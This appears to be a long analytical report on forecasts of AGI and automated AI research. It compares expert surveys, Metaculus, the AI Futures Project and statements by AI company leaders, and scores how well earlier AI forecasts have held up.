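These dates imply a sharp slowdown. When the survey opened, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, so reaching eight hours would take about 2.4 doublings. That would happen in early 2027 at the recent pace of four months per doubling, and in autumn 2027 even at the seven-month pace seen before mid-2024.

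The panel's shorter-term forecasts looked too low within days. Experts expected the longest 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Ramez Naam, converting from benchmark scores, estimates that the best models of September 2026 were well past eight hours. An official result could take longer because, as Kinniment and colleagues warn, capabilities are getting harder to measure.

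LEAP also asked when AGI will arrive. The median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. LEAP's definition of AGI is unusually careful. The AI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

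People often quote such dates without their condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date if that happens. This implies only about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%). The experts' 75% date, under the same condition, is 2065, so a rough interpolation puts the unconditional median around 2057.

Asking what a panel will agree on has caused confusion before. In an earlier wave, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The organisers initially reported this as a 23% chance of the scenario, and changed the wording after critics objected. The two are different because an expert could be certain the scenario won't happen and still expect 23% of the panel to say wrongly that it did.

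A panel's median can also hide how much its members disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. AI solved one of these problems in 2026.

LEAP's members have somewhat raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040. They rated the likely effect on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Over nine months, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Experts now give a 35% chance of level 8 and a 35% chance of a higher level, so there is little consensus among them that AI will be a "normal technology".

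None of those questions is directly about a phase shift. METR (2025) came closer in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the median answers as 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18% on the assumption that AI could beat human researchers on month-long research projects, so most of them evidently thought that even AI that capable would probably not triple the pace. With eighteen respondents, the exact figures are only a rough guide.

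Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has nearly 2,000 responses to its question about AGI. 80,000 Hours reports that as of February 2026 the combined forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020 the median forecast was 50 years away. The dates moved later by two years over the year to February 2026, but that was before Mythos, the burst of mathematical results and METR's audit of Anthropic.

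The Metaculus definition is too strict because it requires general robotic abilities, and an AI could automate all of AI research without them. It is also too loose because it doesn't require the AI to carry out long projects or have original scientific insights, so an AI could meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

### The AI Futures Project's path back to 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI that fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. Its authors' median forecasts were later and highly uncertain. In January 2026, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195.

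By then, the group's dates had moved later. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 until April, when he moved it to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, with more data, they estimated the pace at closer to 75%.

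The group's main tool is the AI Futures Model. It estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need and when a company will reach that level. It then simulates how quickly AI improves at research taste (the skill of choosing promising experiments) and how much the resulting automation speeds up progress.

The hard part is deciding how much effective compute is enough. The original model used time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. They came to prefer the uplift method, which subtracts one from the uplift and extrapolates the remainder. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the extra half doubles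 every six months, engineers will be twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after 18 months.

The August update moved the group's forecasts only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. Less than three months later, after METR's audit, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development substantially. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

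They infer from METR's audit that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, roughly the doubled pace divided by the 1.2-fold pace expected without AI. They estimate that this puts actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Several methods lie behind the new forecast:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
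| Extrapolating research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much uplift each extra ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Extrapolating self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |

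The earliest and latest dates are more than a year apart, mainly because the full model lets automation speed up further progress and most of the simple extrapolations don't. The model's date also moves later if its simulations have to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 as well, because many of those that reach 1.7 by November grow unusually fast.

The mid-2028 date may be too late, because extrapolating uplift ignores the effect of further automation. It may also be too early, because the extrapolation starts from what staff say about their own productivity, and they may exaggerate.

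The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on Anthropic's recent records or on METR's reading of them. An error in either would shift several dates at once. Davidson's model assumes an intelligence explosion, so it can't be evidence that one will happen. It is also unclear whether 18 months of data can support straight-line projections, since the slope of Anthropic's capability index depends heavily on a few models.

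A deeper problem with filtering the model's simulations is that anyone confident in METR's figure has to think the model was wrong, so the simulations that survive aren't a very reliable guide to 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if the speed-up were real, and 10% of the time if it were much smaller. Someone who started with the model's 4% should then give only a 25% chance that the speed-up is real.

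Lifland and colleagues think the model was wrong somewhere. They adjusted its parameters and structure to find the mistake but couldn't reach strong conclusions. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors. Their forecast is best understood as the judgement of people who have thought about this question for years, supported by calculations.

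### Company leaders and other individuals

People who run AI companies mostly give early dates too. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. His argument in *Import AI 455* relies mostly on public benchmarks. He argues that AI research is mainly unglamorous engineering, in which people scale something up, find what breaks and fix it. He thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but may not need to. He expects someone to demonstrate the whole process on a small model before it works on a frontier one.

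Anthropic has also officially forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but considers the forecast unlikely to come true and too vague to test without further definition. It also says that intermediate predictions would have made the forecast more useful by letting outsiders tell early on whether it was on course.

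Two of Google DeepMind's co-founders give timelines in the same range. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported in October that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI is a much lower bar, roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

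Some of the most striking changes in forecasts came from people outside the AI companies. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that AI takeoff would be gradual. He now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to a summary by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Häggström (2026), a mathematician who writes about AI risk, stresses in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that Christiano considers the timing highly uncertain. Häggström has also shortened his own timelines.

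Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR's audit and Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" over 26% of the company's AI research work, up from under 1% six months earlier, but the surge of AI results in mathematics seems to have influenced him most.

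Patel argues that AI research suits AI better than mathematics does. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that AI is automating proofs but has shown little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this limitation matters a lot in mathematics, where the aim is understanding, but much less in AI research, where a company mostly wants methods that work. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers had its main ingredients before 2017, and one of Patel's friends in the field thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier. A tireless AI that connects known ideas might find many such combinations.

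That's a good argument, but the example benefits from hindsight. Researchers in 2015 also had the ingredients of thousands of designs that wouldn't have worked. Testing each design takes chips, whereas a proof checker can reject a bad proof with very little computation.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still agrees with sceptics that today's models can't automate white-collar work, because they don't learn on the job as people do. But he no longer thinks this will stop them from automating AI research first.

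### Forecasters who resisted the November shift

Mowshowitz thinks SAR in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, and that it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He considers it a clear mistake to rule out superintelligence in 2027, and also a mistake to treat it as the default. Many of the November updates looked to him like people catching up on evidence that had been available for months. If he's right, the sudden movement in forecasts was due more to late updating than to AI progress in November.

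Karthik Tadepalli, whose growth model gave uncertain results, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but drew back about two weeks later. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) expects that extra compute for experiments, an explanation METR didn't rule out, accounts for about as much of the acceleration as AI does. A company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress 1.24-fold without any help from AI.

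Tadepalli also tests whether the reported productivity gains are plausible by asking what a company would give up to keep them. In Greenblatt's model, making each researcher seven times as fast is worth about as much as having 50 times as many researchers. That would imply Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than lose its AI, which few people would believe. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of their team's staff. In the same model, this implies that AI makes each researcher about 1.3 times as fast and speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

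He thinks the true effect is slightly higher than that. He also suspects that the form of the question inflates the answers. Someone might report being 12 times as productive but hesitate to claim a gain of 1,100%. AI companies could easily test this in their next staff survey.

Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's recovery. DeepMind's latest models have caught up on many public benchmarks, even though its reported research automation looks closer to OpenAI's than to what METR found at Anthropic. If AI labour were now decisive, a company with less of it should be falling behind. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Google has a lot of computing power, and Anthropic and OpenAI may still be ahead with models they haven't released.

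The forecasts of Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also haven't changed much. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance that better AI software will set off an intelligence explosion in the next three years on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo, his opponent in the discussion, gives over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he still expects AI in 2027 to beat any video game on the Steam store and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

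### Why the dates differ

| Milestone | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | LEAP, spring 2026 | 2028 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts), 2037 (public) |
| SAR | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| SAR | Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| AI research with no human involvement | Clark, May 2026 | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
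| AI that could automate all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| "Minimal AGI" | Legg, November 2026 | 65% before 2028 |
| AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Hassabis, October 2026 | Within two to three years |
| Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Christiano, November 2026 | One in three within a year |
| AI as good as the best experts in every field | Patel, November 2026 | By 2030 |
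| Full automation | Erdil, November 2026 | 2040 (median) |
| AGI, including robotics | Metaculus, February 2026 | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| AGI in non-physical work, if it arrives before 2100 | LEAP, spring 2026 | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) |
| Every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
| Every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% by 2116 |

Different definitions explain much of the gap between these dates. The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 are mostly about AI research or office work, while "every task" also includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery. Someone could expect SAR in 2028 and robots that can do every physical job in 2045 without contradicting themselves. OpenAI's aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 doesn't belong in the table because it is a target rather than a forecast.

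But forecasts still differ widely when the definition is the same. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of volunteers, many of them early in AI careers, who forecast the same "every task" milestone as AI Impacts' respondents. Half of them expected it by 2030, 17 years before the researchers' date. The volunteers were also unusually worried about AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. People who expect AGI soon are much more likely to volunteer forecasts about it, so open forecasting contests will tend to produce early dates.

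In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the Metaculus question's definition of AGI gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2048, whereas Metaculus users now give 25% by 2029. Part of that 19-year gap reflects developments since ChatGPT's release. But in 2023 Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who had studied AI closely, already gave about a 28% chance by 2030. Studying AI seems to lead people to forecast earlier dates, though it's hard to separate what they learn from the beliefs that made them want to study it.

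Private information could justify some of the difference between companies' and outsiders' forecasts. Company staff use models months before the public does, and METR saw evidence at Anthropic that it couldn't publish. But private information can't be the main explanation, because the AI Futures Project's members don't work at an AI company and give some of the earliest dates, and Clark says he formed his view mainly from public evidence. Hassabis, Legg and Erdil all work at Google DeepMind, yet Erdil's date is more than a decade later than the others'.

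Company leaders also have an incentive to give early dates, because they are raising enormous sums of money. But *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that over the previous 18 months the leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters had been much too cautious. This weakens the usual case for adding many years to the leaders' dates. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, warns that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research, and asks the US government to help develop ways to slow it down. Since that request would probably not raise the value of the employees' shares, financial interest seems unlikely to explain all of the early dates.

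Forecasters also have reputations to protect. Kokotajlo is famous for a scenario with "2027" in its title, and a prominent sceptic would be embarrassed to announce a change of mind. It's very hard to say by how many years these incentives shift either side's forecasts.

People who know the evidence well seem to disagree mainly about bottlenecks. Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed the same event over roughly the same period, and both accept that AI is getting much better at research. Suppose two people each give a 60% chance that AI will be able to do all AI research within three years. If one gives an 80% chance that this sets off an explosion in time, and the other gives 25%, their overall estimates are 48% and 15%, close to Kokotajlo's and Erdil's own numbers.

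Forecasters also disagree about what an explosion in AI research would achieve in other fields. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can do all AI research to lead quickly to AI that can do all white-collar work. Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines usually dispute this step, because AI may need data from other fields that it can't collect any faster. METR's audit covers only AI research, so it gives them no reason to change their minds about the rest of the economy. Kokotajlo replies that AI researchers would soon overcome this by inventing systems that learn from far less data.

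A year without an explosion in 2027 would not refute either view, because Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research that year is only slightly more likely than not, and Erdil's 10% to 20% estimate covers three years. The more useful test is whether progress keeps accelerating at companies that have already automated most of their coding.

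## How earlier forecasts have scored

Many of the people who disagree about future AI have made predictions that can now be checked. Over a single year, forecasters have predicted benchmark scores fairly well but badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Over longer periods, they have been far too pessimistic about AI's mathematical ability. Their mistakes about the pace of progress are less consistent, and some forecasters first expected faster progress than occurred, then slower.

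### How scoring works

The Brier score is the mean squared error of a set of probability forecasts. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a 60% forecast for an event that happened is off by 0.4, and the squared error is 0.16. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people about the coming year, including how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of the dangers from its models. Epoch AI reviewed the results.

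| Rating | Median forecast | Did OpenAI raise it? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The mean score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% on every question. If OpenAI had not changed the second rating, the mean would have been 0.12, which is quite good. A few questions are therefore a poor basis for ranking forecasters.

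People also forecast quantities, usually by giving a median and a range. A good forecaster's medians should turn out too low about half the time, so one low median is weak evidence against them. If the forecaster is 80% sure of each range, about 80% of the ranges should contain the true value.

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI in 2050 yet, but we can already check some of its assumptions. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive by combining forecasts of spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms. In a retrospective quoted in the discussion of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander found that she was close on the first two. But she had assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the rate she assumed gives a 3.7-fold gain, while 200% gives a 243-fold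 gain. Cotra had said she was least sure of this input. The check exposed a serious error decades before anyone could score the final date, though getting every input right wouldn't have proved that the model was sound.

### The 2016 survey of researchers

In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how many years it would be until each of 32 tasks had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The tasks ranged from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) judged that AI had done ten of them by February 2023, compared with about nine implied by the researchers' answers.

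Levermore's analysis has two versions with different scores, one on AI Impacts' blog and one on its website. Both also test how the researchers would have scored if they had made all their dates later or earlier.

| Researchers' dates | Brier score, website | Brier score, blog |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as far away | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times as far away | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| As given | 0.21 | 0.19 |
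| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Neither version explains the difference, but the list of milestones on the website supports 0.21. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the researchers had been asked about. Seven tasks then count as 50% forecasts and add 0.25 each. Six tasks that AI had done count as 10% forecasts and add 0.81 each. The other 19 add 0.01 each. The total is 6.8, which divided by the 32 tasks gives 0.21. If just one of the six had been judged not done, the score would be 0.19. Levermore admits that these judgments are somewhat subjective (one task was to "answer unanswered questions well"), so the gap between the two scores is too small to matter.

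In both versions, the researchers' own dates scored better than any of the shifted ones, so the researchers got the overall pace about right. Their score of 0.21 isn't impressive, though, because someone who knew in advance that ten of the 32 tasks would be done, and gave each one a 31% chance, would have scored the same.

The forecasts were good on average, but they also had large errors in both directions. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The researchers' median date for a robot that folds laundry as well as a person was early 2022, but in late 2026 Ege Erdil still listed laundry-folding at about human speed among his predictions for 2027. The researchers thought AI would take 50 years to generate and prove top theorems, with a 10% chance of this happening by 2026. AI proved the Riemann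 hypothesis that year, although a person had posed the problem.

The form of the question also affected the answers. The median answer was ten years when researchers were asked how long it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of creating a top-40 song, but 27.5% when they were asked for the chance that AI could do so within ten years. Levermore scored only the first kind of question because the second wasn't due to resolve until 2026.

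### Superforecasters and domain experts

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled by the time of its analysis. Four of the 38 concerned AI.

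| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

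Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. But all four outcomes depended on rapid improvement in language models, so they are not four independent tests.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' caution helped them on climate technology, where progress was disappointing. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Superforecasters seem to generally expect new technology to arrive slowly, which is right for most technologies but has led them to underestimate AI progress.

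Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule. This is partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly or events that rarely happen. Still, a forecast that puts AI progress well below its trend needs a good reason.

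The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters had different views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found almost no correlation. A good record on benchmarks therefore doesn't seem to help much in deciding whose long-term views to trust. More evidence will come in 2030, the deadline for a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

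### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest survey tested the forecasts of a much more bullish group. Their predictions of benchmark results were much more accurate, though they had to look only a year ahead.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is an expert's solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
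| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

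The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. These errors offset each other when the two groups were combined, so the overall forecast was almost perfect.

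On Cybench, some forecasters didn't extrapolate the trend, and others thought companies would avoid publicising high scores because they might attract scrutiny. Forecasters also underestimated how much AI could help people with little training make biological weapons. Epoch AI considers this the main reason they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for that risk.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. About two-fifths of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included out-of-date revenue for OpenAI. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, and the 3.4-fold growth that the median respondent expected would have taken it to about $22 billion. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold, faster than even some of the most bullish people in the field expected.

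People who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted benchmark scores about equally well. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The two groups may therefore disagree more about what high scores imply than about how fast scores will rise.

Cotra finished third of the 421, but her prediction of about $17 billion on the revenue question, one of the most important, was wrong by almost half. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had "completely bombed" it. Her benchmark forecasts were mostly too high, except on FrontierMath, where she had answered about a week before o3.

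### Time horizons in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's spring 2026 survey forecast an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos was already within 10% of that before the survey closed. At the latest doubling time, closing the gap would take about two weeks.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, gives that doubling time as 3.6 months. The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week. In April, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, about an eighth of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. If the work week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the same ratio gives an 80% horizon of five hours now. Extrapolating from Mythos instead gives about ten hours. Either way, the panel's median is almost certainly too low.

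The panel would have done better by continuing the recent trend. At one doubling every four months, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April becomes 6.4 hours by the end of December. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours matches the older trend of one doubling every seven months, which had ended in mid-2024, almost two years earlier. The experts may have had other reasons for caution.

Cotra made a milder version of the same mistake. On 14 January 2026, she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. She had started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and added some time in case the recent acceleration was real. Seven weeks later, she considered the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 hadn't reached 24 hours, but it had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and most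 of the year remained.

Simple extrapolation would again have worked. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours in November 2025, and three doublings over the following year give about 38 hours, very close to the 40 hours in the late November 2026 update. Cotra's revised guess of over 100 hours by the end of 2026 now looks too high, because at the latest pace the horizon would be only a little over 50 hours by New Year. But METR has since added more open-ended tasks, so the comparison isn't exact.

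Her forecasts about mathematics also failed. She was about 80% confident that AI still wouldn't be able to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would publish. The wave of AI proofs in the autumn leaves little doubt that it can.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* includes enough numbers to check against actual progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, gave each of its predictions for 2025 a pace, where 1 means progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

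The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Time horizons grew at almost exactly the pace in the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the published graph, which contained an error.

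The overall figure depends on how the results are combined. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the categories instead, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would have dominated the result. That choice is sensible, but averaging the individual predictions would also have been easy to defend and would have given a higher score.

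The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmarks and data centres, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. AI raised researchers' productivity by only 17% as much as the scenario predicted. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its estimate of AI's usefulness at the start of 2025 had been too high because it published the scenario before METR's trial found that AI was slowing developers down.

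By July, with more data, the authors estimated the pace at about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%, depending on the method. They had removed some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so faster progress explains only part of the increase. They also found new errors in the scenario, which had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026 and the leading American company having much better security by then. Neither had happened. They considered their forecast of public concern about AI their largest error.

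*Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", so a pace below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the forecast failed.

### Too fast, then too slow

The scenario's authors moved their dates later during 2025, as part of a wider swing in forecasts. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's first reasoning models convinced many people early in 2025 that AGI was close, and how forecasts then moved to even later dates than before.

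By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had a new model and more confidence in it. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of extrapolating to an automated coder had given almost the same answer. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's audit. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given that result less than a 4% chance. If the 1.7 figure is right, the forecast's squared error is at least 0.92, where the worst possible is 1.

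The largest reversal was in AI's effect on research. In February, this was the area furthest behind *AI 2027*, but by November the group thought it was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that change must come from better measurement, since the February estimate used very little data about AI companies.

Lifland's adjustments show how correcting one error can lead to another. The original model behind *AI 2027* had predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, and he had set his own forecast at 2030 to allow for unknown problems. In August the later date seemed more accurate to him, so he again set his forecast later than the new model's. By November he expected SAR, a more advanced milestone, in 2027.

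Ryan Greenblatt's record is similar. In early 2025 he saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. Greenblatt (2025) acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this hadn't happened, although horizons had been doubling every 135 days that year. He then forecast a doubling about every 170 days, which would give a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. At the latest pace, that horizon would arrive around March 2027.

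Greenblatt's forecast that AI would speed up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 looks too low next to the estimate of 1.7. But METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI accounted for 80% of that smaller speedup, it would be speeding up progress about 1.2 times, which is in the middle of Greenblatt's range. The August model's error would also be much less serious.

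### Claims by company leaders

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The blogger jessicata, who grades a collection of AI predictions every year, judged this false by September. Commenters argued over whether he meant lines of code or useful work, and Anthropic or the whole industry. In May 2026, eight months after the deadline, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, the company most likely to meet the target.

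The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) noted that two other predictions for 2025 had failed. Elon Musk had said chatbots would become smarter than humans, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said fully autonomous AI would join the workforce. Musk then predicted that AI would be "smarter than any human at anything" by the end of 2026. In METR's November tests, AI was still worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

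Narrower claims have held up better. Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By METR's 50% measure, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February. OpenAI says it met its goal of building an automated research intern by September, though it defined the goal and judged the result itself. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" isn't due until early 2027. Redwood Research, using its own more precise definition, gave that forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

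jessicata found that most of the predictions about 2025 in the collection had overestimated AI. But it is a convenience sample, and people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make memorable predictions about next year. Predictions that little will change attract less attention, even when they are right. One that did get attention came from the critic Gary Marcus, who correctly said that no AI system would complete more than four of a set of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

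Essays that make many predictions at once are somewhat less vulnerable to this problem. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from an influential 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast AGI by 2027. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to grade, and one, that openly available models would fade away, was clearly wrong.

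### Which errors recur

Forecasters have most often underestimated AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and overestimated it where progress depends on the physical world or on how people behave. Robots, autonomous workers and public concern arrived later than predicted, while milestones in mathematics often arrived decades early. Revenue is an exception, because it depends on customers deciding to pay, yet it grew faster than even optimists expected.

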